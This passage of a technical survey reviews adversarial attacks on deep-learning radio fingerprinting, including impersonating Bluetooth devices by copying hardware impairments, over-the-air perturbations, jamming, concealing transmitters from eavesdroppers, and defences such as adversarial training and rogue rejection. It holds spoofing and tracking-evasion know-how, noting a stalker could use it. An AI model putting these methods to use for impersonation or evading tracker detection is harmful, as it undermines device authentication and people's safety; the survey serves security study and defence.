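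In *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to build these limits into the calculation. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries to change the classifier's scores while keeping the bit error rate and the transmitted energy below fixed limits. Because the attacker cannot know the next packet or its channel, they looked for one jamming waveform, or one filter for the attacker's own signal, that works across many recorded inputs.

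Restuccia and colleagues tested this on classifiers that take raw samples as input, using recordings of 500 WiFi devices and 500 aircraft transponders and a simulated channel for the attacker. When that channel was good, jamming reduced accuracy on the ten best-recognised WiFi devices from 70% to 20% in some cases. They could not report bit error rates because the recordings were fixed, so the limit on errors appears in their equations but not in their results.

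In their imitation test, the attacker could not imitate the ten WiFi devices that the classifier recognised least reliably, but succeeded 28%, 35% and 62% of the time with three of the best-recognised ones. The opposite would be expected if loose profiles were easy to forge. A plausible reason for the result is that a closed-set classifier rarely outputs the labels of devices it recognises badly, so a forger has little chance of obtaining one.

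Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022) built a testbed with five software-defined radios of the same model for the journal version of *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*. The classifier identified the genuine radios only 59% of the time. When five attacking radios sent their own signals, the classifier mistook them for the radios they were meant to impersonate 20% of the time, which is chance level for five devices. Replaying recorded signals raised this to 30%. A filter trained using only the classifier's outputs raised it to 79%, and to 97% when the researchers allowed more distortion.

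The last figure is hard to read as successful copying, because the classifier identified forgeries as the imitated radios much more often than it identified the radios themselves. The filter probably learned what this classifier responds to most strongly, as the generator in *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* seems to have done. The account of the filter's results also does not specify whether radios transmitted the filtered signals before the classifier received them.

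Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, transmitted their perturbations over the air using a platform called RAFA. They identified three obstacles: the attacker does not know the classifier's input, shares no clock with the other radios, and cannot control how the channel changes the perturbation. RAFA starts from a universal perturbation and optimises it to work across random timing and phase errors. It estimates the attacker's channel from signals the base station already sends, since a radio path is the same in both directions.

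RAFA's main target was FIRE, a neural network that predicts the channel from a base station to a phone or other client. With the client at 16 positions in a laboratory, RAFA lowered the quality of the prediction by an average of 4.1 decibels, from a baseline of 17.8. Random noise with the same size limit lowered it by about 2 decibels, as did an ordinary universal perturbation that did not account for timing or the channel. A perturbation that exploits a network's weaknesses on a computer may therefore be no more effective than noise when sent by radio. RAFA also increased the typical error of a localisation network, initially 1.04 metres, by 71 centimetres, while noise increased it by 2 centimetres.

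RAFA did not attack transmitter identification, and its attacker had the advantage of staying in one place. Calculating a perturbation for FIRE took 13 seconds on average. At the experiment's 5-gigahertz frequencies, a wavelength is about 6 centimetres, which a person walking at 2 metres per second covers in 0.03 seconds. In a busy room, the channel could change many times before the perturbation was ready.

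The attacker's hardware adds its own distortions, so *SATversary* (2025), a study of satellite fingerprinting, sends each attack message through two software-defined radios joined by a cable and uses an emulator to imitate the satellite channel. In other experiments, arbitrary waveform generators, laboratory instruments that can produce almost any signal very precisely, have copied signals along with their fingerprints, but *SATversary* excludes these instruments because they are expensive. *Sticky Fingers* reports that a similar attempt to copy signals using software-defined radios at lower sampling rates had limited success.

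### Starting after the packet has begun

An attacker who wants to disturb a packet must first notice it, and by then part of the preamble has passed. Ma and colleagues simulated this delay for LoRa with a universal perturbation. In the simulation, the attacker needed the first two of the preamble's eight chirps to detect the packet and align with it, and began to interfere after a further delay of up to 1 millisecond, about the length of one chirp. The perturbation therefore missed roughly the first 25% to 37% of the preamble. (Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so at ordinary distances nearly all of the extra delay is an allowance for processing.)

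They compared this delayed perturbation with one that covered the whole preamble in perfect alignment, one that ran continuously without alignment, and random noise. Full coverage worked best. The delayed version came second, ahead of the unaligned one, and approached full coverage as its power increased, so an attacker can compensate for the delay with more power, at least in simulation.

Ma and colleagues then combined the delay with an unfamiliar network, different devices and later days, obstacles they had previously tested separately. At a PSR of −18 decibels, a perturbation computed on a GRU network caused the victim's convolutional network to misidentify 81.7% of packets, while noise of the same power caused it to misidentify about 0.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for what seems to be the same attack test, without explaining the difference. Both attack results are close to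 the 90% ceiling for a universal perturbation against ten devices.

The paper presents this as an attack "in practical settings", but software again added the perturbation to finished spectrograms, and nothing was transmitted. The simulation accounts for the late start but omits the conversion of the perturbation into a waveform, the effects of the attacker's hardware, and the relative phase of the attacker's and victim's signals. The experiment is good evidence that a partial perturbation can fool these networks, but it does little to show that a transmitter could deliver one.

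### Copying a device's impairments

Instead of disturbing another device's packet, an attacker can build a new one with the target's flaws already in it. Albousayri and Hamdaoui did this for Bluetooth Low Energy in July 2026. Their method estimates eight numbers from a recording of the target:

- the carrier frequency offset and a constant phase offset
- the deviations in two modulation settings, which determine how smoothly and how far the frequency shifts between bits
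- the gain and phase parts of the I/Q imbalance
- the DC offset on I and on Q

The attacker then enters these values and any chosen message into a standard formula for a Bluetooth signal. Because the flaws and the message are separate inputs, the attacker, unlike in a replay attack, does not need to reuse old packets.

Nobody knows the true impairments of a commercial chip, so Albousayri and Hamdaoui could not train their estimator on correct answers. Instead, they had it estimate the eight values from a recording, rebuilt the signal from those values and the decoded bits, and trained the estimator to reduce the difference between the rebuilt signal and the recording. A second version of the attack also adjusts the forged signal slightly, using the gradient of a surrogate classifier.

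The list omits the power amplifier. This probably matters little for Bluetooth Low Energy, which encodes bits as shifts in frequency and keeps the signal's amplitude nearly constant, so an amplifier that saturates at high amplitudes distorts every sample in about the same way. For signals whose amplitude varies, including many WiFi signals, the same eight values would leave out part of the fingerprint.

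The tests used 31 development boards of one type and two software-defined radios, one for the victim and one for the attacker. Under direct injection with 12 enrolled devices, both versions of the attack obtained the chosen identity more than 97% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. The result held even when the attacker had neither the victim's receiver nor its classifier.

The PGD baseline shows why tests of an attack should also check whether the message survives. With a small perturbation limit, PGD did only a few percentage points better than guessing. The larger limit that gave about 63% success with full access also produced a bit error rate of 14.63%, or about one wrong bit in seven. If errors were independent, a 100-bit message would arrive intact about once in seven million attempts, so an impersonator could match the fingerprint and still fail to send a readable message.

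Copied impairments succeed less often when all 31 devices are enrolled, but their success rate of 39.6% to 50.3% is still well above the 3% expected by chance. Albousayri and Hamdaoui attribute the decline to devices with similar flaws, which also make legitimate devices harder to identify. They describe averaging over 30 different subsets of devices at each size, but there is only one subset of 31, so the result for 31 covers less variety than the others.

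Another experiment tested whether the copied impairments hold for parts of a signal that the attacker never used. The attacker estimated the impairments from the first half of each recording, and the victim classified only the second half. The attack's success dropped by an average of only 8.5% to 13.7%, so the estimates capture something more lasting than the pattern of a particular bit sequence.

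For the over-the-air tests, the attacker transmitted on a Bluetooth channel absent from all the training data.

| Attacker's link to the victim's receiver | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Cable | About 38 dB |
| 1.5 metres, clear line of sight | About 26 dB |
| 1.5 metres, large metal reflector in between | 13.5 to 16 dB |
| 7 metres, many echoes | 9 to 13 dB |

Success fell steadily as the signal-to-noise ratio dropped, so the attack worked best over the cable and worst at 7 metres. Albousayri and Hamdaoui present the individual rates only in a graph. The reflector also caused a loss of at least 10 decibels without moving the attacker further away. The attack path added a frequency offset of about 870 hertz and tiny DC offsets. Correcting for these errors raised success by up to 20% and brought the results close to those of direct injection.

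The victim classifier's input considerably affected how easy it was to fool. Classifiers that used raw samples were the easiest to fool under direct injection, and those that combined amplitude, phase and spectrum were also vulnerable. Two inputs designed to suppress the channel, both based on the logarithm of the spectrum, were harder to attack. The phase derivative, which is the change in the signal's phase from one sample to the next, was the hardest. It also gave the highest accuracy on genuine devices in new conditions, so in these tests the input that was most robust to the channel also best resisted forgery. Xu and colleagues had warned that signals with similar raw samples may differ in features designed to withstand the channel.

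The same ranking broadly held over the air. However, the text states, probably in error, that attack success against the phase derivative and the two spectral inputs fell as the signal-to-noise ratio increased, which is the reverse of the main result.

None of these inputs was an image, but one, the difference between the log spectra of the signal's two halves, comes close. Apart from a scaling factor, it is a channel-independent spectrogram with a single column. The attack's moderate success against this input suggests that spectrogram classifiers would be vulnerable too, though a forger would have to match many more columns in a full image.

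With constellation images, the receiver's corrections would largely remove frequency offset, one of the two impairments that best distinguished the Bluetooth devices, so the classifier would have to rely on fainter traits. A typical constellation image contains 100,000 samples, while the Bluetooth classifiers used 220 at a time. Averages over the larger number are about 21 times as precise, so an image could show copying errors that are invisible in the Bluetooth tests. It is not known whether a network would detect them.

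### Jamming the fingerprint or the message

If an attacker only wants a receiver to reject genuine messages, ordinary jamming may be enough. Fingerprinting could make this easier, because a receiver that checks fingerprints might reject a message it can still read. *Sticky Fingers* tested this on Iridium satellites, using the fingerprinting system from *Watch This Space*. That system, which works on the waveform and makes no image, compares the header of each message with an earlier one from the same transmitter and rejects the message if the two differ too much.

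They mixed noise into the received signal for 33 days and collected 540,066 messages. In further tests, they added noise or a steady tone to clean recordings in software. The table gives the interference power, relative to the satellite's signal, at which half of the messages failed.

| What failed | Interference | Relative power |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Noise (calculated) | −2.98 dB |
| Fingerprint check | Tone 10 kHz from the carrier, added in software | −2.68 dB |
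| Fingerprint check | Noise, mixed in by hardware | −0.94 dB |
| Fingerprint check | Generated noise, added in software | −0.66 dB |
| Fingerprint check | Recorded noise, added in software | 0.18 dB |
| Fingerprint check | Tone at the carrier frequency | 16.27 dB |

Hiding the fingerprint took at least as much power as jamming the message, and with the most effective tone, the difference was only 0.3 decibels. The researchers conclude that adding a fingerprint check does not make denial of service much easier.

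The comparison is slightly uneven because it tests the fingerprint against a tone and the message against noise. A rough calculation that ignores background noise suggests that a tone would block half of the messages at about −2.7 decibels, so the conclusion still holds when both are tested against a tone. The hardware result is less certain because the printed formula finds the noise by subtracting amplitudes, whereas independent signals add in power. If the formula was applied as printed, −0.94 decibels would correspond to a true ratio of about +4 decibels, which would make the fingerprint look even more robust. The software tests do not involve this step.

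The two tones had very different effects. A tone at the carrier frequency shifts every sample by the same amount, while one 10 kilohertz away moves the samples around a small circle. The researchers suggest that their network mainly detects relative changes within the waveform, so a constant shift hardly affects it. A constellation image shows the samples' positions directly, so a classifier that uses such images might be much more sensitive to a constant shift.

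Satellite signals are so noisy that a fingerprinting system has to learn to ignore noise. *Sticky Fingers* cautions that systems trained on cleaner signals from the ground may be easier to disrupt. The paper tests only standard jamming. An attacker who designed a waveform against this network might need less power, but the paper leaves that test to future work.

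## Perturbations that hide a transmitter's identity

A transmitter can alter its own signal to avoid being tracked by an eavesdropper's fingerprinting system. It is in a much better position than an outside attacker because it can change its samples in software before they reach the antenna. An outsider has to detect another device's packet, align a perturbation with it and rely on the two waves combining as planned. AlHazbi and colleagues knew of no hardware that could rewrite another radio's samples in mid-transmission. When the transmitter adds the perturbation itself, the perturbation and the signal travel along the same path, so their power ratio is the same at every receiver. The transmitter also does not have to imitate a particular device, since any wrong identity conceals its own.

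The main limit on these perturbations is that the intended receiver must still decode the message and may need to identify the sender. The transmitter also rarely knows which classifier an eavesdropper uses, or whether anyone is listening.

### Random noise at the source

In *HidePrint*, Oligeri and Sciancalepore hide the fingerprint by having the transmitter add random noise to every I/Q sample after modulation. The noise has zero mean and a standard deviation σ that ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 relative to the normalised signal. At σ = 0.02, the noise has roughly 0.04% of the signal's power, a PSR of about −34 decibels.

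Ten transmitters sent BPSK, first over a cable and then over the air in an office where people were moving around. Each recording lasted five minutes and used one noise level. The eavesdropper's classifier was ResNet-18, trained on constellation images of 100,000 noise-free samples.

Over the air, the network's accuracy fell from 0.96 without noise to 0.56 at σ = 0.01 and 0.16 at σ = 0.02, compared with 0.1 for guessing. Over the cable, it was 0.25 at σ = 0.01 and no better than guessing at σ = 0.02. Gaussian, Laplacian, uniform and impulse noise were equally effective. A version of the network that used 10,000 raw samples at a time was easier to defeat, doing no better than guessing at σ = 0.01.

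The noise lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 0.1 decibels, but the size of the drop depends on how noisy the link already is. If the signal's power is 1, adding 0.0004 to the noise power lowers the ratio by 0.1 decibels on a link at about 18 decibels, but by 7 decibels on a link at 40. BPSK would still be easy to decode at the remaining 33 decibels, though modulations with more constellation points tolerate less noise.

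### What the noise leaves behind

Noise this weak cannot have erased every trace of the hardware. Averaged over 100,000 samples, it moves the centre of a cloud by only about 0.00006, so a DC offset of 0.002 would still be easy to measure. The noise more likely disturbed finer details that the network had learned to use.

A second experiment supports this reading. When the eavesdropper trained on labelled recordings at all the noise levels, accuracy over the cable recovered to about 0.66. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim, repeated in the version published in June 2026, that σ = 0.02 prevents fingerprinting in every scenario considered. The satellite classifier in *Sticky Fingers*, trained on very noisy signals, also withstood far stronger noise.

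An accuracy of 0.66 may also be enough to track a device that transmits for a long time. Each image uses 0.4 seconds of signal. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 images, or 8.4 seconds, would identify the right device about 94% of the time. But the classifier may repeatedly confuse the same two devices, in which case voting helps less.

Part of the original fall in accuracy may have come from restarting the radios, which can change their fingerprints, because the noisy recordings were made separately from the noise-free ones used for training. The steady decline from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.02 suggests that the noise had a real effect, but a second set of noise-free recordings, made after a restart, would show how much of the fall came from restarting.

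Concealment worked better against an eavesdropper looking for one particular device. Oligeri and Sciancalepore trained a separate autoencoder on each transmitter's noise-free images, and each autoencoder rejected almost all of its transmitter's noisy images. When trained on images from every noise level, the autoencoders accepted, on average, about two-thirds of the images they should have rejected.

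Communications of the ACM describes a scheme that gives a Bluetooth device a false frequency offset and picks a new one only when the device changes its address, every 15 to 20 minutes, so the device seems to have been replaced by another. If the offset changed at random all the time, an eavesdropper could average out the changes and find the true offset. The offset stays within the ±150 kilohertz that the Bluetooth Low Energy standard allows, and receivers can still decode the signal.

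The same technique could help a stalker avoid detection. *AirCatch* (2026) uses frequency offsets to detect hidden Bluetooth trackers that keep changing their addresses, but states that a tracker with a randomised offset might escape.

### Letting one receiver in

Noise also hides the device from receivers that are supposed to recognise it. Oligeri and Sciancalepore's solution is to vary the noise level according to a shared secret. In time slot tᵢ, device k uses noise level

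nᵢ = H(sₖ | tᵢ) mod M

where sₖ is a secret seed, M is the number of levels, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns the seed and the time into a number that nobody can predict without the seed. With six levels from σ = 0 to σ = 0.05, a hash of 20 leaves a remainder of 2, which selects σ = 0.02. An authorised receiver does the same calculation and picks a classifier trained for the current levels. In simulations based on the recordings, this raised accuracy to 0.96, compared with 0.66 for the eavesdropper trained on everything.

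According to the paper, the receiver needs 210 classifiers, which is the number of ways to choose six items from ten. But if each of ten devices can use any of six noise levels, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. The receiver could instead train one network with 60 outputs, one for each device at each level, and use only the ten that apply in the current slot. An eavesdropper with the same recordings could train that network too, and would only need to identify the device, not the noise level, so its best accuracy may be higher than 0.66.

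Using a shared seed also removes much of fingerprinting's appeal, because a device that can store a seed and compute a hash could authenticate itself cryptographically.

*Secrets in Radio Waves* (2026) hides a binary identifier in the waveform of the preamble, where only a receiver with the matching extractor can read it. The LoRa prototype carries 120 secret bits. An attacker could record and replay a fixed identifier, so the identifier has to change with every packet, for instance by including a timestamp or counter. It supplements cryptographic authentication.

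### Noise from a second radio

Owners who cannot modify their device's software can use a separate radio nearby to transmit the noise, which researchers call friendly jamming. In *Preventing Radio Fingerprinting through Friendly Jamming* (2024), a low-power jammer that was not synchronised with the transmitter reduced the accuracy of image classifiers to chance level, without causing bit errors over a cable. However, an eavesdropper that retrained on jammed signals regained an accuracy of 0.9 or more. As with *HidePrint*, much of the protection depended on the eavesdropper not having trained on the noise.

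A jammer's protection also depends on where the eavesdropper is. Suppose the jammer's noise is just strong enough to hide the transmitter's identity from an eavesdropper equally far from both radios. In open space, an eavesdropper one metre from the transmitter and ten metres from the jammer would receive noise 20 decibels weaker relative to the signal. Noise added inside the transmitter does not weaken relative to the signal when the eavesdropper moves closer.

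Irfan, Al-Malki and colleagues (2026), in *Radio Jamming Against Device Fingerprinting in Power Line Communications*, showed that a wireless jammer can even protect devices that communicate over electrical wiring from fingerprinting. In their tests with nine USRP X310 radios sending BPSK, jamming obscured the fingerprints, and bit error rates stayed acceptable in most configurations. They point out that a hostile jammer could use the same effect to disrupt an operator's own fingerprinting system.

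### Perturbations computed in advance

Most of the power in random noise goes into changes that hardly affect the classifier. A transmitter with access to the classifier, or to a good surrogate, can put more of its power into changes that do affect it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for the mobile standard LTE in *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation* by altering the pilot signals, known symbols from which the receiver estimates the channel.

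A convolutional network identified two USRP B210 radios and three LimeSDR radios with 99% accuracy from their pilots, as received by a third B210. Lu and colleagues used FGSM to perturb the pilots, and could hide the fingerprint even when they changed only the 10% of pilot values that most influenced the classifier. Changing 20% of the values this way hid the fingerprint better than adding random noise of the same strength per value to all of them.

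The perturbation limit never exceeded 0.04 in the concealment tests, well below the 0.16 above which the bit rate dropped sharply, so the message still got through. The unit of this limit is unclear, because it is a change in amplitude in the equations but a noise power in the text. For pilots with a power of 1, a limit of 0.04 would give a PSR of about −25 decibels if it is an amplitude, or −14 decibels if it is a power. Both are stronger than the noise in *HidePrint* at σ = 0.02, so the two studies do not show which kind of perturbation hides a device with less power.

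The calculation assumes a great deal of knowledge. Lu and colleagues compute the perturbation for the signal as the classifier receives it, and then divide by the channel to find what to transmit:

x′ = (Y + δ′ − n) / H

Here Y is the received signal, δ′ the perturbation, n the noise and H the channel. In the experiment, the intended receiver also ran the classifier, so the transmitter could learn both the channel and the network, which a hidden eavesdropper would not reveal. Lu and colleagues expect perturbations computed on a substitute network to work as well, but their tests used the gradients of the classifier under attack.

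### An eavesdropper that uses spectrograms

Yuan and Sahay tested what happens when that expectation fails. Their eavesdropper decides whether a WiFi signal comes from one of five trusted transmitters or one of 25 untrusted ones, without identifying the specific device. Ten of the untrusted transmitters are absent from its training data.

The eavesdropper's input is a 50 by 12 spectrogram of 256 samples, made with a 50-sample window that advances 20 samples at a time. Only 11 full windows fit, so the twelfth presumably includes padding. Without perturbations, the eavesdropper correctly classified 87.91% of signals from a day not used for training, and the intended receiver, which used raw samples, correctly classified 88.40%.

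The transmitter computed its perturbations with FGSM and PGD on the intended receiver's raw-sample network. The receiver knew about the perturbations and removed them with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to turn perturbed signals back into clean ones. The eavesdropper neither knew about them nor had an autoencoder to remove them. Yuan and Sahay compared eavesdroppers whose hidden layers matched the receiver's with others that used a smaller network.

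| Eavesdropper | Lowest accuracy under FGSM | Lowest accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | About 30% | About 20% |
| Spectrogram, same hidden layers as the receiver | Nearly 60% | About 60% |
| Spectrogram, different hidden layers | About 80% | About 80% |

Knowing less about the receiver thus helped the eavesdropper, because a perturbation made for one network transfers less well to a different design.

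Yuan and Sahay report accuracy, precision (the share of signals assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of signals in a class that are assigned to it). Together, these imply that one of the two classes makes up about three-quarters of the test signals, so an eavesdropper that always guessed that class would be right about 75% of the time. If the perturbed signals had the same mix, an accuracy of 80% is only slightly better than that, and 60% is worse. The spectrogram clearly weakened the attack, but the eavesdropper may still have learned little about who was transmitting.

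An accuracy of 20% also conceals the transmitter poorly, because with only two possible answers, an eavesdropper who noticed the pattern could reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time. To hide the transmitter, the perturbation should make the answers uninformative rather than wrong.

Yuan and Sahay also gave an eavesdropper constellation images. FGSM with a limit on each value lowered this eavesdropper's accuracy by 17 percentage points and the spectrogram network's by 4. The comparison is weak evidence about the usual constellation images, because each image in this test spread 256 samples over 10,000 tiles, leaving at least 97% of them empty.

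### Why the perturbation may not carry over

One likely reason is that a spectrogram discards phase. Let S be the clean signal's value in one cell of the transform and Ψ the perturbation's. The power in that cell changes by

|S + Ψ|² − |S|² = 2 Re(S · Ψ*) + |Ψ|²

where Re takes the real part and Ψ* is the complex conjugate of Ψ. The first term vanishes when the two are a quarter of a cycle apart, and for a weak perturbation the second term is tiny. A network that uses raw samples registers both perturbations in full, so one that works mainly by shifting phases loses most of its effect in the spectrogram.

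Yuan and Sahay offer a different explanation, based on frequency. In their data, perturbations limited in total power mostly changed the high frequencies, and those limited in each value mostly changed the low ones. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output, and found that the eavesdropper relied mainly on the middle frequencies. Their theorem that such perturbations barely alter the spectrogram depends on these observations.

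The theorem is worded too broadly. The transform does not remove the perturbation's energy, so the high or low frequencies must change. The assumptions imply only that the middle frequencies barely change. Those assumptions describe one dataset and one set of networks, and SHAP showed occasional exceptions even there.

Another of their results fits the frequency explanation poorly. Under attack, an eavesdropper that used the Fourier transform of the whole signal, without dividing it into time steps, was up to 60 percentage points less accurate than the spectrogram network. If the perturbation affected only unimportant frequencies, this eavesdropper should have resisted it too. If its network received phase as well as strength, the spectrogram's loss of phase would explain the difference better.

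Spectrogram classifiers are not generally immune to adversarial perturbations. Ma and colleagues' universal perturbations fooled even classifiers unfamiliar to the attacker, although the surrogate model used the same kind of spectrogram as the victim.

### When the transmitter knows about the spectrogram

Yuan and Sahay also tested a perturbation tuned to the spectrogram. They gave the transmitter full knowledge of the eavesdropper's network, used the network's gradient to alter the spectrogram values, and converted the result back into a waveform with the inverse transform. The eavesdropper's accuracy fell to a low level as the perturbation grew stronger, so the spectrogram protected the eavesdropper only when the perturbation was not designed for it.

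Such a transmitter may be able to do even more than their method shows. Because the windows overlap, the altered values are inconsistent with one another, and the inverse transform can only approximate them. Computing the gradient with respect to the raw samples would avoid this. A transmitter could also search for one perturbation that works on both raw samples and spectrograms, which would suit the more realistic case where the eavesdropper's input is unknown.

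Perturbing only the preamble may cause errors in the data, although Yuan and Sahay argue that it cannot change the bit error rate because it leaves the data alone. A WiFi receiver estimates the channel from the preamble and uses the estimate to decode everything after it. Lu and colleagues saw this effect in LTE, where strong perturbations of the pilots reduced the bit rate. A receiver that removes the perturbation before estimating the channel might avoid the problem, but an ordinary WiFi receiver would not remove it.

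An eavesdropper can also respond by adding antennas. *CSI Obfuscation* (Stephan, Euchner and ten Brink, 2025) studied transmitters that hide their location by passing the signal through a random filter. This works only against single-antenna receivers. Every antenna receives the same filtered signal, so comparing the signals from two antennas cancels the filter and leaves the difference between their radio paths. The comparison also cancels the transmitter's hardware distortions, so it would not reveal a fingerprint, but an eavesdropper who can locate a device continuously may be able to follow it without one.

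## Defences and how they were tested

An operator can retrain the classifier on attacked inputs, let it reject signals unlike those of any enrolled device, or check only whether a transmitter is the device it claims to be. Researchers have tested all three defences, but few tests used images, and even fewer involved an attacker who transmitted a signal. Ma and colleagues (2025) fooled several spectrogram classifiers with their perturbations and called for a defence, but did not test one.

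### Two ways to train on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data. In its usual form, each attacked input keeps the label of the device that really sent it, and training looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ in S that most increases the loss for input x. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. A successfully attacked image has a much higher loss than the clean one, so correcting it can reduce the loss far more.

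In adversarial training, the inner problem is to find the perturbation that most increases the network's loss. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate the solution with FGSM or PGD. If the approximation misses the worst perturbations, the network never trains on them.

A forged image has no true device label, because no enrolled device sent it. A defender can instead add an "attacker" class, output K + 1, and train the network on forgeries with that label, so that it learns to recognise an attack rather than ignore it. Papangelo and colleagues used this extra class against generated constellation images. For altered images they apparently kept the true labels, since their results list only the six devices.

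### Results on constellation images

Papangelo and colleagues trained the classifier on some of their GAN's images and tested it on others. It rejected more than 99% of the generated images, while its accuracy on genuine ones fell from 100% to 98%. They do not report whether it classified the remaining 2% as forgeries or attributed them to the wrong device.

The network may have reached 99% without learning much about radio hardware. It could have recognised generated images by their impossible sample counts, or by regular patterns left by the layers that enlarge the image. A transmitter that followed the generator's plan would leave no such traces, because the receiver would count real samples. The 99% therefore applies to direct injection, where simply checking the total sample count might already catch many forgeries.

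For the denial attack, the team retrained the classifier on images altered at strength 5 and tested it at strengths 1 to 5. At low strengths it identified every device perfectly except device 5. At strength 5, average accuracy was about 0.81, and accuracy for device 5 was 0.52. If each device supplied the same number of images, the other five averaged

(6 × 0.81 − 0.52) / 5 ≈ 0.87

Papangelo and colleagues attribute the low average to device 5, but that device accounts for less than half of the gap between the average and 1. If the other five devices had stayed at 1, the average would have been 0.92.

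Retraining clearly helped device 5, which the original classifier had misidentified every time. But the paper describes the alterations as random changes, so the network learned to tolerate a certain kind of noise. The min-max objective instead requires training on the worst perturbation the attacker can find.

### Results on raw samples

Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, computed the gradient for their attack, but on raw I/Q samples rather than images. They used recordings of two LoRa devices and simulated an impostor for each device by drawing samples from a smoothed version of that device's I/Q distribution. Small networks took 32 samples at a time and identified the device, detected impostors, or did both. The attack used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −3 decibels,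 which gives the perturbation half the signal's power.

The table shows their results for convolutional networks.

| Network's task | Perturbation computed for | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after | Accuracy without an attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the device | Same network | 98.7% | 0.3% | 96.0% |
| Name the device | Impostor detector | 56.2% | 2.8% | 96.3% |
| Name the device | Both networks | 69.4% | 6.8% | 90.2% |
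| Both tasks: naming | Both tasks | 90.6% | 6.1% | 89.4% |
| Both tasks: impostors | Both tasks | 72.3% | 6.0% | 95.0% |

In the first row, the retrained network made errors on 0.3% of attacked signals but on 4% of clean ones. This result is suspiciously good, because a perturbation with half the signal's power seems to have made the devices easier to tell apart.

A likely reason is that FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation. Against a linear classifier with two devices, it adds one pattern to every signal from device 1 and the opposite pattern to every signal from device 2. A network trained on such signals can learn to identify the device from the pattern. It could not do this if an attacker computed the perturbation differently. Sagduyu and Erpek caution that the defence may not work against types of attack absent from the training.

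A harder test gave more modest results. *Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Specific Emitter Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used real signals from 20 transmitters and tested FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, another iterative attack. Attacks at −25 decibels cut accuracy from 99% to below 10%. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 69% against FGSM at −22 decibels but lowered it to 96.49% on clean signals. The defence failed against attacks above −10 decibels.

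The defence failed at −35 decibels on simulated transmitters that differed less from one another. This suggests a limit that better training may not remove. If the permitted perturbation is larger than the difference between two devices, an attacker can turn one device's signal into the other's, and no classifier can then identify both correctly.

### What the tests left out

The experiment on constellation images used the same GAN and the same method of altering images for training and testing. It therefore does not show how well the defence would work against an unseen generator, a stronger gradient attack or an attacker who knew about the defence.

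The extra class covers only what its training images have in common, so it may not cover forgeries from an unseen generator. Albousayri and Hamdaoui forge signals from a formula with eight hardware values, so their forgeries would not show the traces of a neural generator. A network trained to spot one GAN cannot be expected to reject them.

Dhakal, Shekhar and Niure Kandel (2025), in *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting*, trained a classifier for seven software-defined radios on genuine signals only. It rejected any input whose highest softmax probability was below a threshold. They set the threshold using an eighth radio, then tested the system on two more radios and 1,000 signals from a GAN. The system achieved an F1 score of 0.987 for detecting rogues on the data used to set the threshold, but the eighth radio was the only rogue in those data, so the score does not cover forged signals.

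The test with forged signals was fairly mild, because the generator had not been trained against this classifier and its signals made up only about a fifth of the rogue inputs. The threshold was also very low, at 0.1987. With seven devices, the highest probability is always at least 1/7 (0.143), so the system rejected a signal only when the network gave all seven devices nearly equal probabilities. An attacker who could use the classifier's gradient could probably easily raise the highest probability above 0.1987. Cao and colleagues had already found that even a threshold of 0.95 let through most of an untrained impostor's frames.

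A defence can defeat FGSM's single step by making the gradient misleading at the starting point. PGD may still succeed because it recomputes the gradient at each step. A fair test would therefore run PGD on the retrained network, from several starting points and with enough steps that more would not help. Testing with perturbations computed on the old network shows only whether the decision boundaries have moved.

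An attacker who knows about an "attacker" class may not need a new method. Targeted PGD raises the probability of the chosen device, which lowers the probability of the attacker class because the probabilities add up to one. A forger could also train a new generator against the retrained classifier and penalise images that it assigns to the attacker class. The operator could then add the new generator's images to the training data, and the forger could train again, so testing a single round is little evidence of the eventual outcome.

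### Rejecting unfamiliar devices

A system can also reject forgeries without ever seeing one, by learning what genuine signals look like. The vision transformer of Ma and colleagues (2026), which names LoRa devices from two channel-independent spectrograms, has a second branch for this purpose. An autoencoder compresses the 2,048 features of a packet to 256 numbers and rebuilds them. If v is the original list of features and v̂ the rebuilt one, the system calculates the root-mean-square error e between them and decides

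legitimate if e ≤ τ, rogue if e > τ

*PAST-AI* trained one autoencoder per satellite, but here a single autoencoder serves all ten enrolled devices. It can be used to check whether a packet resembles those from the enrolled devices in general, but not whether the packet came from the device whose identity it carries. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) concerns the radio system that ships use to report their identity. It cites a satellite benchmark which similarly shows that rejecting unknown signals does not guarantee that a system identifies known ones correctly.

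The rogue devices were five ordinary LoRa boards that sent normal packets. None imitated an enrolled device or perturbed its signal, so the test measures how well the system detects unenrolled devices, not how well it resists active attacks. The table gives the range of results across the five boards at each of the four test locations. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the proportion of rogue packets accepted equals the proportion of genuine packets rejected.

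| Signal-to-noise ratio | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 dB | 0.985 to 1 | 0.2% to 4.8% |
| 30 to 40 dB | 0.812 to 0.991 | 5.2% to 34% |
| 20 to 30 dB | 0.725 to 0.915 | 17% to 38.6% |
| 10 to 20 dB | 0.557 to 0.701 | 35.1% to 50.8% |

Between 20 and 30 decibels, the system still classified 91.1% of genuine packets correctly, but it could not reliably distinguish unenrolled devices from enrolled ones. Rejection is harder because the system has no examples of the devices it must reject. Unenrolled boards of the same type as the enrolled ones were generally the hardest to detect.

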